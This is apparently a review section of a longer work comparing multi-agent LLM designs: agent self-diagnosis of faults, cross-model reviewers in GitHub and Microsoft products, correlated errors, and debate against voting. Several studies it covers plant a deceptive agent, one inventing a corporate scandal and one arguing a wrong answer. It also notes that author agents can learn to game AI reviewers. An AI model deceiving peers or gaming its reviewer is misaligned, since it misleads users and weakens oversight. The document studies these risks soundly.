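An outside reviewer has to understand everything the team did, which is hard when the record is long. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) instead has the agents that did the work look for the cause of its failure. Each agent writes a report on its own conduct and on anything suspicious it noticed in the others, then votes privately on which agent or other component was at fault. In a second version, the agents read everyone's reports before they vote. In a third, they also question each other.

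The most demanding test used a simulated trading firm with twelve agents. In each session, one agent had instructions that made it go wrong, for example by inventing a corporate scandal. For comparison, a single outside evaluator running on the same model read the whole record at once and tried to identify that agent. The table shows the share of 102 sessions in which each method identified exactly the right agent.

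| Method | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outside evaluator | 53.9% | 33.3% | 40.2% |
| Agents report, then vote privately | 85.3% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Agents read all reports, then vote | 36.3% | 34.3% | 53.9% |
| Agents read reports, question each other, then vote | 66.7% | 48.0% | 50.0% |

Private votes without any exchange worked best with all three models. The failure after the agents read each other's reports came from a harmless oddity in the firm's data feed, which contained financial results from after the simulated trading date. This was unrelated to the planted fault, but most of the reports mentioned it. Agents that had read those reports often added the analyst who used the feed to their suspects, so that analyst received at least as many votes as the real culprit. The outside evaluator also tended to blame the same analyst.

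Private voting beat the outside evaluator in all nine combinations of three failure sets and three models, and eight of the differences were statistically significant. On shorter records from other teams, where no single oddity drew every agent's attention, sharing the reports made agents agree more often but did not significantly change how often they were right.

Part of this advantage probably comes from voting. Twelve agents that each write a report and then vote use at least 24 model calls, while the evaluator uses one, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did not try a vote among several outside evaluators. Their software also used the true number of faulty components and named exactly that many, whereas the evaluator could name any number or none. Every session contained a fault, which also favored the agents. The experiments therefore can't show how often the agents accuse someone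 when nothing has gone wrong, and an operator who doesn't know whether there was a fault would need that rate.

After a failure, it is worth asking each agent separately what it noticed, before any of them reads another's account. This is a narrower recommendation than letting the team review itself.

### Reviewers in products

Companies have begun to sell cross-model review, mostly citing their own tests as evidence. GitHub tested its reviewer, Rubber Duck, on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult problems from real software projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4 as its reviewer, closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 alone. On problems that involve at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, the reviewer raised Sonnet's score by only 3.8%. GitHub also gives convincing examples of individual catches. In one, the reviewer noticed that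 a loop kept overwriting the same entry, which silently dropped three of the four search categories.

These are GitHub's own claims, and they don't isolate the benefit of using a second company's model. GitHub doesn't report a run in which Sonnet reviewed its own work with the same amount of computation, or how many of the reviewer's objections were wrong. GPT-5.4 may also just be better at programming than Sonnet.

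In May 2026, GitHub added Claude as a reviewer for Copilot sessions led by a GPT model, and GPT-5.5 as a reviewer for sessions led by Claude (GitHub, 2026). Having GPT-5.5 review Claude's work resembles the arrangement that did harm in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues. In Copilot, however, GPT-5.5 only raises objections, and Claude decides whether to change anything. That should prevent some of the needless rewrites, but we would need to count accepted and rejected objections to know how many.

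Microsoft uses a similar pairing for research reports. *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* describes Critique, a feature of Microsoft's Researcher agent in which GPT drafts a report and Claude reviews it. According to Microsoft, Claude also edits the report to strengthen its structure and completeness before the user sees it.

The evidence for Critique comes from DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks in ten fields. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, reports that Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity's research agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The two products differ in much more than the review step, so this comparison can't show what Critique contributes. The relevant baseline would be Researcher without Critique,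 or with GPT reviewing its own draft.

longform.social's *Microsoft adds multi-model AI to Copilot Researcher, raising accuracy stakes* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that the largest gain was in breadth and depth of analysis, at 3.33 points. A second pass that fills gaps in a report would be expected to help most there. It is a different achievement from catching false statements, which is what most people would want a reviewer for.

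### What reviewers leave out

A reviewer can also make work worse by removing what was unusual about it, even without adding an error. Rohit Krishnan tested this informally in a blog essay, *LLM councils show groupthink* (2026). He gave several models sixteen open-ended prompts, half on strategy and half on writing, then combined their answers in three ways: another model blended them into one text, the models reviewed each other's answers before a chair wrote the final version, or a model picked the best answer.

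Krishnan used a model to break each answer into separate ideas and group those that meant the same thing. Two judges rated the ideas without knowing which model had produced them or whether they had been kept. Of the good ideas that only one model had produced, blending kept 22% and peer review kept 24%. Peer review kept about a third of the good ideas that several models had produced. One lost idea, from a plan to recover damaged customer data, was to ask users to confirm their shipping address the next time they logged in.

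A single text of normal length can't contain everything from several answers, so losing three-quarters of the good ideas is less serious than it sounds. The preference for shared ideas is more interesting, and it resembles the way human groups dwell on facts everyone already has. But the evidence for it is weaker, since Krishnan notes that there were few shared ideas to count. The counts also seem rough. Picking a single answer kept 37% of the ideas unique to one model but only 24% of the shared ones, even though shared ideas appear in more of the answers and should usually be more likely to survive.

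Adding more AI reviewers may not bring back unusual judgments. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The AI reviewers agreed with each other too much, both on the same paper and across different papers. Rewriting a paper with a language model could also significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. An agent team could unintentionally exploit the same weakness if its author agent learns what its reviewer favors, and the reviewer's approval would then become a less reliable sign of quality over time.

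Keeping the separate answers is one way to limit the loss. Microsoft's Researcher also has a mode called Model Council, in which GPT and Claude each write a full report on the same question. Microsoft says the user receives both reports and a summary. A reader who suspects that the summary left something out can check the originals, but then has two more reports to read.

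## Does a team of different models make fewer shared errors?

In the experiments on cross-model review, it was hard to tell whether a second model helped because it was different or because it was better. The same is true of mixed teams. Their potential gain depends on how often their models get the same questions wrong.

### How alike are different models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models made more similar mistakes when they shared a developer or architecture, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even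 when they shared neither.

*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measures how much more often two models agree than their accuracy alone would predict. The correction is needed because accurate models often agree simply by being right. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, both are right on 81% of the questions. The measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option. The paper also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

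Part of this trend may come from the tests. As models improve, ambiguous questions and faulty answer keys account for more of the answers still marked wrong, and good models should give the same answers to those questions. But some questions are probably hard for every model, as parts of the missile problem were for Knight and Leveson's programmers. Whatever the cause, shared errors help explain why the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* was worth so few independent votes.

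Choosing models from different developers still seems to help somewhat. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) used language models to check factual claims in biographies. Two judges from OpenAI, one six times the size of the other, scored 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of judges from different developers scored between 0.32 and 0.57. These scores include agreement on correct verdicts, so they don't measure how many errors the judges share.

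### Why personas made teams worse

The biographies were one of five tasks in a much larger experiment on what kind of diversity makes debate effective. The other four were simple arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, with 100 questions each. Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models from eleven families, with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, in more than 5,500 runs. In the standard debate, three agents each answered and then revised twice, producing nine answers in total. To match this, the vote counted nine separate answers.

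Across the four question sets, uniform teams without personas averaged 84.4% accuracy with debate and 84.8% with voting, compared with 80.4% for a single answer. The experiment then tested whether varying the agents' personas, sampling temperature or underlying models gave debate an advantage.

The 50 personas were deliberately strange and included a Gothic novelist, a Soviet-era bureaucrat and a Zen master who speaks in koans. To measure how different two personas were, Ferreira and colleagues compared the model's own internal representations of their descriptions. If the similarity between two personas is s, their diversity score is

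1 − s²

Two personas with a similarity of 0.95 score about 0.1, and two with a similarity of 0.5 score 0.75. The score for three personas is the determinant of their similarity table, and it also approaches zero when any two are nearly the same. For each model, the researchers scored all 19,600 possible trios and tested eleven, ranging from the most alike to the most different. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with a debate without personas.

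| Task | Three most similar personas | Three most different personas |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −4.3 | −2.7 |
| MMLU | −4.2 | −1.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | −7.3 | −4.4 |
| Biographies (share of checkable claims that were right) | −7.1 | −3.8 |

Even the most different personas made the teams less accurate on average, so the drop came mainly from using personas at all. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that playing a role takes up capacity that a small model needs to answer the question. More capable models lost less accuracy, which supports this explanation.

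They attribute the extra harm from similar personas to three agents in nearly the same role being biased in the same direction. A vote cannot remove a bias that most members share, whereas agents in different roles may make different mistakes. This is plausible, but the agents' first answers give it little support. If different roles led to different mistakes, agents with less similar personas should have disagreed more, and they didn't.

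The most similar trios may also have contained worse personas. Ferreira and colleagues describe the personas in these trios as near-copies that judge everything by a single metric, and the amount by which individual personas reduced performance varied by 21 points. One persona in the set is a financier who "evaluates every move solely on ROI", an instruction to judge by something other than whether the answer is right.

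The effect also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the arithmetic questions, the most different personas lowered Ministral-3-8B's accuracy from 96% to 54% but raised Phi-4's from 66% to 93%. And because the tested personas were so odd, the results are weak evidence about ordinary professional roles, such as a cardiologist on a medical question.

### Why temperature changed nothing

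Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next word. Designers of uniform teams sometimes give each agent a different temperature, hoping for more varied answers. Ferreira and colleagues tested this without any debate, comparing votes in which every answer used a temperature of 1.0 with votes in which temperatures ranged from 0.5 to 1.0. Across all 23 models and four question sets, the average difference was between 0.1 and 0.4 points, depending on the number of votes, and could easily be due to chance.

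Running copies of one model at different temperatures may not remove their shared errors. Suppose a model must choose between two one-word answers and gives the wrong one 60% of the time at a temperature of 1.0. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares both probabilities and rescales them to add to 100%, so the wrong answer appears 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 69% of the time. The wrong answer is more likely at both temperatures, so a majority vote over many samples returns it either way. The effect is less predictable over a long chain of reasoning, but the agents still have the same knowledge and misconceptions.

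Raising the temperature can produce more varied answers without making the team more accurate. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran debates among ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B at temperatures of 0.4 and 0.7. Before debate, at least one agent had the right answer on 75.3% of difficult MMLU questions at the lower temperature and 80.3% at the higher. After debate, the team's accuracy was 60.7% at the lower temperature and 61.7% at the higher, a difference well within chance.

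### Mixed teams in a debate and in a vote

Different models are trained differently, so they should be more likely to make different mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues built 80 teams of three models, with no two from the same developer and generation. They graded each model as strong, middling or weak by its average accuracy alone, with cut-offs at 85% and 60%, and used every combination of grades. They compared nine answers from a debate with nine separate answers, three from each model. The table gives the average accuracy for some of the combinations.

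| Team | Debate | Vote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong models | 93.7% | 93.2% | +0.4 |
| Three middling models | 87.0% | 88.2% | −1.2 |
| One middling, two weak | 80.8% | 83.7% | −2.9 |
| Three weak models | 75.6% | 76.7% | −1.1 |
| All 80 teams | 88.4% | 89.4% | −1.04 |

The overall loss of 1.04 points is small but probably real. Its confidence interval runs from 0.52 to 1.61, and a repeat with different questions gave a loss of 0.93. The vote also used far fewer tokens. In the uniform teams, a debate used about 3.4 times as many tokens as a vote with the same number of answers. With the same number of tokens as the debate, the vote could have included more answers.

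During the debates, agents across the study switched from wrong to right answers nearly twice as often as from right to wrong. When most of the first answers were wrong, mixed teams overturned the majority 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for uniform teams. Mixed teams still lost to the vote because voting used the same number of answers slightly more effectively.

In a test with ten of the teams, a vote on the three first answers was right 84.6% of the time. One exchange raised this to 87.2%, but a second, which required another three answers, added only 0.2 points. By then the agents had read each other's work, so their final three answers were less independent than nine separate ones. Separate answers also give the vote several samples from each model, which helps when a model makes an occasional mistake.

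When Ferreira and colleagues gave more weight to models that had been more accurate alone, the vote's lead grew to 1.35 points. The lead was the same on new questions that were not used to set the weights.

Debate and voting showed no clear difference in teams of five agents built from four different models, with one model used twice. When the repeated model was the weakest one, debate beat the vote on MMLU by 2.8 points. This was one of 20 combinations of team type and question set, so the result may be luck, or it may be that a weak model benefits from reading the answers of several better ones, as in Wynn and colleagues' arithmetic debates.

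### Beating the best member

Mixed votes improved the most on a single answer from the team's best model. Debate beat that answer by at least ten points in 19 cases, all of them weak or middling teams on knowledge questions. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points for debate and 16.4 for the vote. The vote also gained at least ten points in 22 cases where debate did not, while debate did so without the vote in only four.

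Ferreira and colleagues recommend pooling several small models and taking a vote. A developer whose only alternative is one answer from one small model would gain a lot from this. But the comparison is between nine answers and one, and many of these models improved just as much when the vote was over nine answers from the same model. On MMLU, LFM2.5-8B-A1B was right 61% of the time with one answer and 79% with nine. Ministral-3-8B rose from 64% to 78%. To show that mixing models helps, a mixed vote would have to beat a vote over nine answers from the best model in the group.

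Some of the single-answer scores are also suspiciously low. Llama-3.2-3B scored 17% on MMLU, where random guessing among four options would score 25%. The scoring software marks unreadable answers as wrong, so this model probably failed to follow the answer format on many questions. A vote among nine answers can succeed even if only some are readable, so voting would raise the model's score without correcting any reasoning.

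### Why studies of mixed teams disagree

The best-known argument for mixing models is *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks and found that they often failed to beat a single model that reasons step by step or takes a majority vote over its own answers. Using different models within the same debate methods consistently improved performance, and the paper called this mixing a universal antidote. But according to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the study did not match tokens or cost, and its debate systems beat a vote in only 19% of the comparisons he extracted. Even a large improvement from mixing can leave a debate method worse than a vote.

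*M3MAD-Bench* compared mixed teams with a stricter baseline, the best uniform team. Each mixed team had three agents running on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It tested three methods: ordinary debate, debate between agents using different reasoning strategies, and adversarial debate, in which one agent has to oppose another. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of text questions and three sets of questions about images.

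| Method and questions | Worst uniform team | Mixed team | Best uniform team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate, text | 63.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Different strategies, text | 54.1% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Adversarial debate, text | 45.9% | 62.4% | 66.2% |
| Ordinary debate, images | 29.3% | 61.9% | 62.6% |
| Different strategies, images | 26.3% | 58.3% | 63.2% |
| Adversarial debate, images | 27.3% | 49.6% | 46.0% |

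Only one of the six mixed teams beat the best uniform team, but all six came much closer to it than to the worst. A mixed team can therefore limit the damage from choosing a bad model when a developer doesn't know in advance which will do well. If the developer can test the models first, using the best one throughout would usually have worked as well or better. The comparison did not include a vote among the same mixed models.

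Bertalanič and Fortuna's results for mixed teams were worse. Their main experiment used teams of ten agents that all ran the same model (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B). The questions came from GSM-Hard, which puts larger numbers into school arithmetic problems, and from five difficult MMLU subjects. After their first answers, the agents either revised twice while reading the other nine agents' work, or revised twice alone and then voted.

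Debate scored lower than revising alone in all six combinations of model and test, although it used more than twice as many tokens. In five of them, the gap was between 1.7 and 6.0 points. In the sixth, Ministral on GSM-Hard, debate reached 20.7% and revising alone reached 48.3%. The smaller gaps are less certain than they look, because Bertalanič and Fortuna mostly treated three runs on the same 100 questions as 300 separate questions. Qwen3-8B-think, a model trained to reason at length, scored 90% on the MMLU questions after debate, compared with 86% in a vote on the first answers. On GSM-Hard, it scored 72% after debate and 73% in the vote.

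Bertalanič and Fortuna built each mixed team from five copies of one model and five of another. The table compares each mixed team with the better of the two uniform teams.

| Team and test | Mixed, debate | Best uniform, debate | Mixed, revising alone | Best uniform, revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama, GSM-Hard | 33.7% | 58.8% | 35.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen and Llama, MMLU | 48.3% | 60.7% | 51.7% | 66.7% |
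| Llama and Ministral, GSM-Hard | 62.0% | 39.3% | 50.0% | 48.3% |
| Llama and Ministral, MMLU | 48.0% | 62.0% | 54.5% | 65.3% |

The mixed team did worse in six of the eight comparisons, three with debate and three in which agents never read each other's work, so debate alone can't explain the loss. Half of each mixed team runs on the weaker model, which is the obvious cause but may not explain all of it. On the MMLU questions, the mixed teams' debate scores were about five points below the average of the two uniform teams.

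One of the comparisons is also doubtful. Before the agents communicated, at least one agent in the mixed Qwen and Llama team was right on only 19.3% of the GSM-Hard questions. The figure was 39.7% for ten copies of Qwen and 45.3% for ten copies of Llama, and a team with five of each should not do so much worse than both. The mixed team may have had harder questions, or something may have gone wrong in the run. The one large gain, from 39.3% to 62.0%, should also be treated with caution because there were only two pairs of models and 100 questions per test.

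Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from their baselines, because the same result can be evidence for or against mixing models depending on the comparison. Suppose a uniform team of model A is right 80% of the time, a uniform team of model B 60%, and a mixed team 74%. The mixed team does better than the average uniform team, which is right 70% of the time, but worse than the team of A. If a vote among separate answers from A and B is right 75% of the time, the mixed team's discussion has added nothing.

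The strength of the members also matters, because a much weaker model's extra mistakes can outweigh the benefit of diversity. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, both debate and voting became less accurate as weaker models replaced stronger ones, and having more model families in a team did not make up for this.

Limits on text length can also distort the results. In long debates, the accumulated messages sometimes filled the space available to a model, which then returned an empty answer. Ferreira and colleagues' uniform teams initially scored 1.84 points below a vote, but the gap almost disappeared when the affected models had more space. On GPQA, a limit on reasoning cut off the separate answers instead, which gave debate a 3.2-point lead. With a higher limit, the vote led by 0.6 points, again within chance. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that 82% of Ministral's final answers in one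 debate were unreadable because the model had run out of tokens. Raising the limit reduced the gap between debating and revising alone from 26.3 points to 3.3.

### More accurate, or fewer shared errors?

A team can make fewer shared errors without becoming more accurate. Suppose a uniform team and a mixed team each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. The uniform team's members all give the same wrong answer on 16 of those questions, while the mixed team's members do so on only six. A person who checks every split vote can then catch 14 of the mixed team's errors but only four of the uniform team's. The advantage is smaller if the mixed team also splits more often on questions it gets right, because the person then has more to check.

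Accuracy can also rise while shared errors stay as common as before. If a stronger model replaces a weaker one, the team gets more questions right, but its members may still give the same wrong answer whenever they fail.

Kim, Garg and their coauthors, and Goel and colleagues, measured shared mistakes directly, but they compared individual models, not working teams. Ferreira and colleagues say that mixed voting benefits from models that fail on different questions, but they measured the vote's accuracy, not how much the models' errors overlapped. The hand-sorted failures in M3MAD-Bench include agents that reinforced each other's mistakes, but the counts do not separate mixed teams from uniform ones. None of these team experiments compares how often mixed and uniform teams agree unanimously on a wrong answer.

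Bertalanič and Fortuna come closest to measuring shared errors, because they recorded how often at least one of the ten agents was right. Subtracting that percentage from 100% gives the share of questions that all ten got wrong, though not necessarily with the same answer. The table shows this share for the MMLU questions.

| Team | After debate | After revising alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 25.7% | 12.3% |
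| Llama | 30.7% | 10.7% |
| Ministral | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen and Llama | 35.0% | 18.7% |
| Llama and Ministral | 34.5% | 15.0% |

On these questions, the mixed teams were more likely than any of the uniform teams to have every agent wrong, whether or not the agents read each other's work. Debate made this more common, with all ten Qwen and Llama agents wrong on 25.3% of the questions before they read each other's work and 35.0% afterward. When they revised alone instead, the rate fell to 18.7%.

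This is evidence against the idea that mixing models automatically prevents shared errors, but the measure makes erratic teams look better than consistent ones. Each question has four options, so ten agents guessing at random will include at least one right answer 94% of the time. Llama had the lowest figure after revising alone, although its vote was right on only 47.7% of the questions. A better test would compare how often mixed and uniform teams of equally accurate models agree on a wrong answer.

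### When one member is hostile

Mixing models may also help when one member of a team is trying to mislead the rest. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding a different model makes a team easier or harder to mislead. They started with three copies of Llama-3.1-70B, which debated 262 difficult mathematics problems over five rounds. They then replaced one copy with either an honest or a hostile version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They told the hostile version to commit to a plausible wrong number and argue for it briefly, without checking or hedging.

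The table shows what the honest agents did. The first two columns cover their first revision, and "ended wrong" includes changes from one wrong answer to another.

| Third member | Answers changed | Changes that ended wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Llama | 12.3% | 89.1% | 42% |
| Honest gpt-oss-120b | 42.2% | 35.2% | 71% |
| Hostile gpt-oss-120b | 44.2% | 90.0% | 22% |

The honest outsider led the others to change their answers more often, and most of those changes were corrections. With GPT-4.1 in place of Llama, the honest outsider also lowered the share of changes that ended wrong, from 73.6% to 58.8%, while a hostile outsider raised it to 75.7%. A team of very small models showed the same but weaker pattern on GSM8K.

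With the hostile outsider, the Llama team's agents changed their answers much more often, and changes to a wrong answer rose from about 11% of all answers to about 40% (the first two columns multiplied together). Nilayam and colleagues emphasize the share of changes that ended wrong, which rose only from 89.1% to 90.0% because it doesn't count how often agents changed their answers.

This affects how much risk a developer should accept. Using the share of harmful changes, Nilayam and colleagues calculate a break-even point:

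benefit of an honest outsider / (benefit of an honest outsider + harm from a hostile one)

For the Llama team, the break-even probability that the outsider is hostile is 53.9/(53.9 + 0.9), or 98%, so adding one would be worthwhile unless it was almost certain to be hostile. Measured by final accuracy, the break-even probability is only 29/49, or 59%, because an honest outsider adds 29 points and a hostile one takes away 20. Even the lower figure may be too high for a team whose mistakes are serious, because it gives lost and gained points equal weight.

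In a second experiment, Nilayam and colleagues put the hostile agent in the original team and ran it on the same model as the others. They then replaced one of the two honest copies with an honest gpt-oss-120b. For questions that every honest agent had right at the start, they counted how often at least one of those agents ended up wrong.

| Original model and test | No hostile agent | One hostile agent | One hostile agent and an honest outsider |
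|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science (SciBench) | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The last column counts the outsider as one of the two honest agents, so the figures could improve just because the outsider rarely gives up a right answer. That can't fully explain the Llama result. Without the outsider, at least one of two Llama agents gave up a right answer on 30.8% of the questions, so they averaged at least 15.4% each. With the outsider, at least one of the two honest agents did so on only 6.1%, so the remaining Llama agent almost certainly resisted better too. For GPT-4.1 on mathematics, the figure was 9.1% without the outsider and 5.4% with it. Each GPT-4.1 agent might have given up right answers on only half of 9.1%, which is less than 5.4%, so the outsider alone could account for the improvement.

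The experiment also can't show that the outsider helped because it was different. It may have been better at mathematics than the models it joined, and a stronger model from the same family might have given the same protection. The prompt's description of the outsider could matter too, since labeling a peer as a member of another group can change how much weight models give its answer. The test problems all have answers that an agent can check, so an honest outsider would probably find it harder to expose a hostile agent in a debate about a plan or a forecast.

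If the agents voted on their first answers, the hostile agent would have one vote and no chance to persuade anyone. If the two honest agents were both right, they would outvote it. If only one of them was right, discussion could still help, provided the mistaken honest agent was more likely to follow the correct one than the hostile one.
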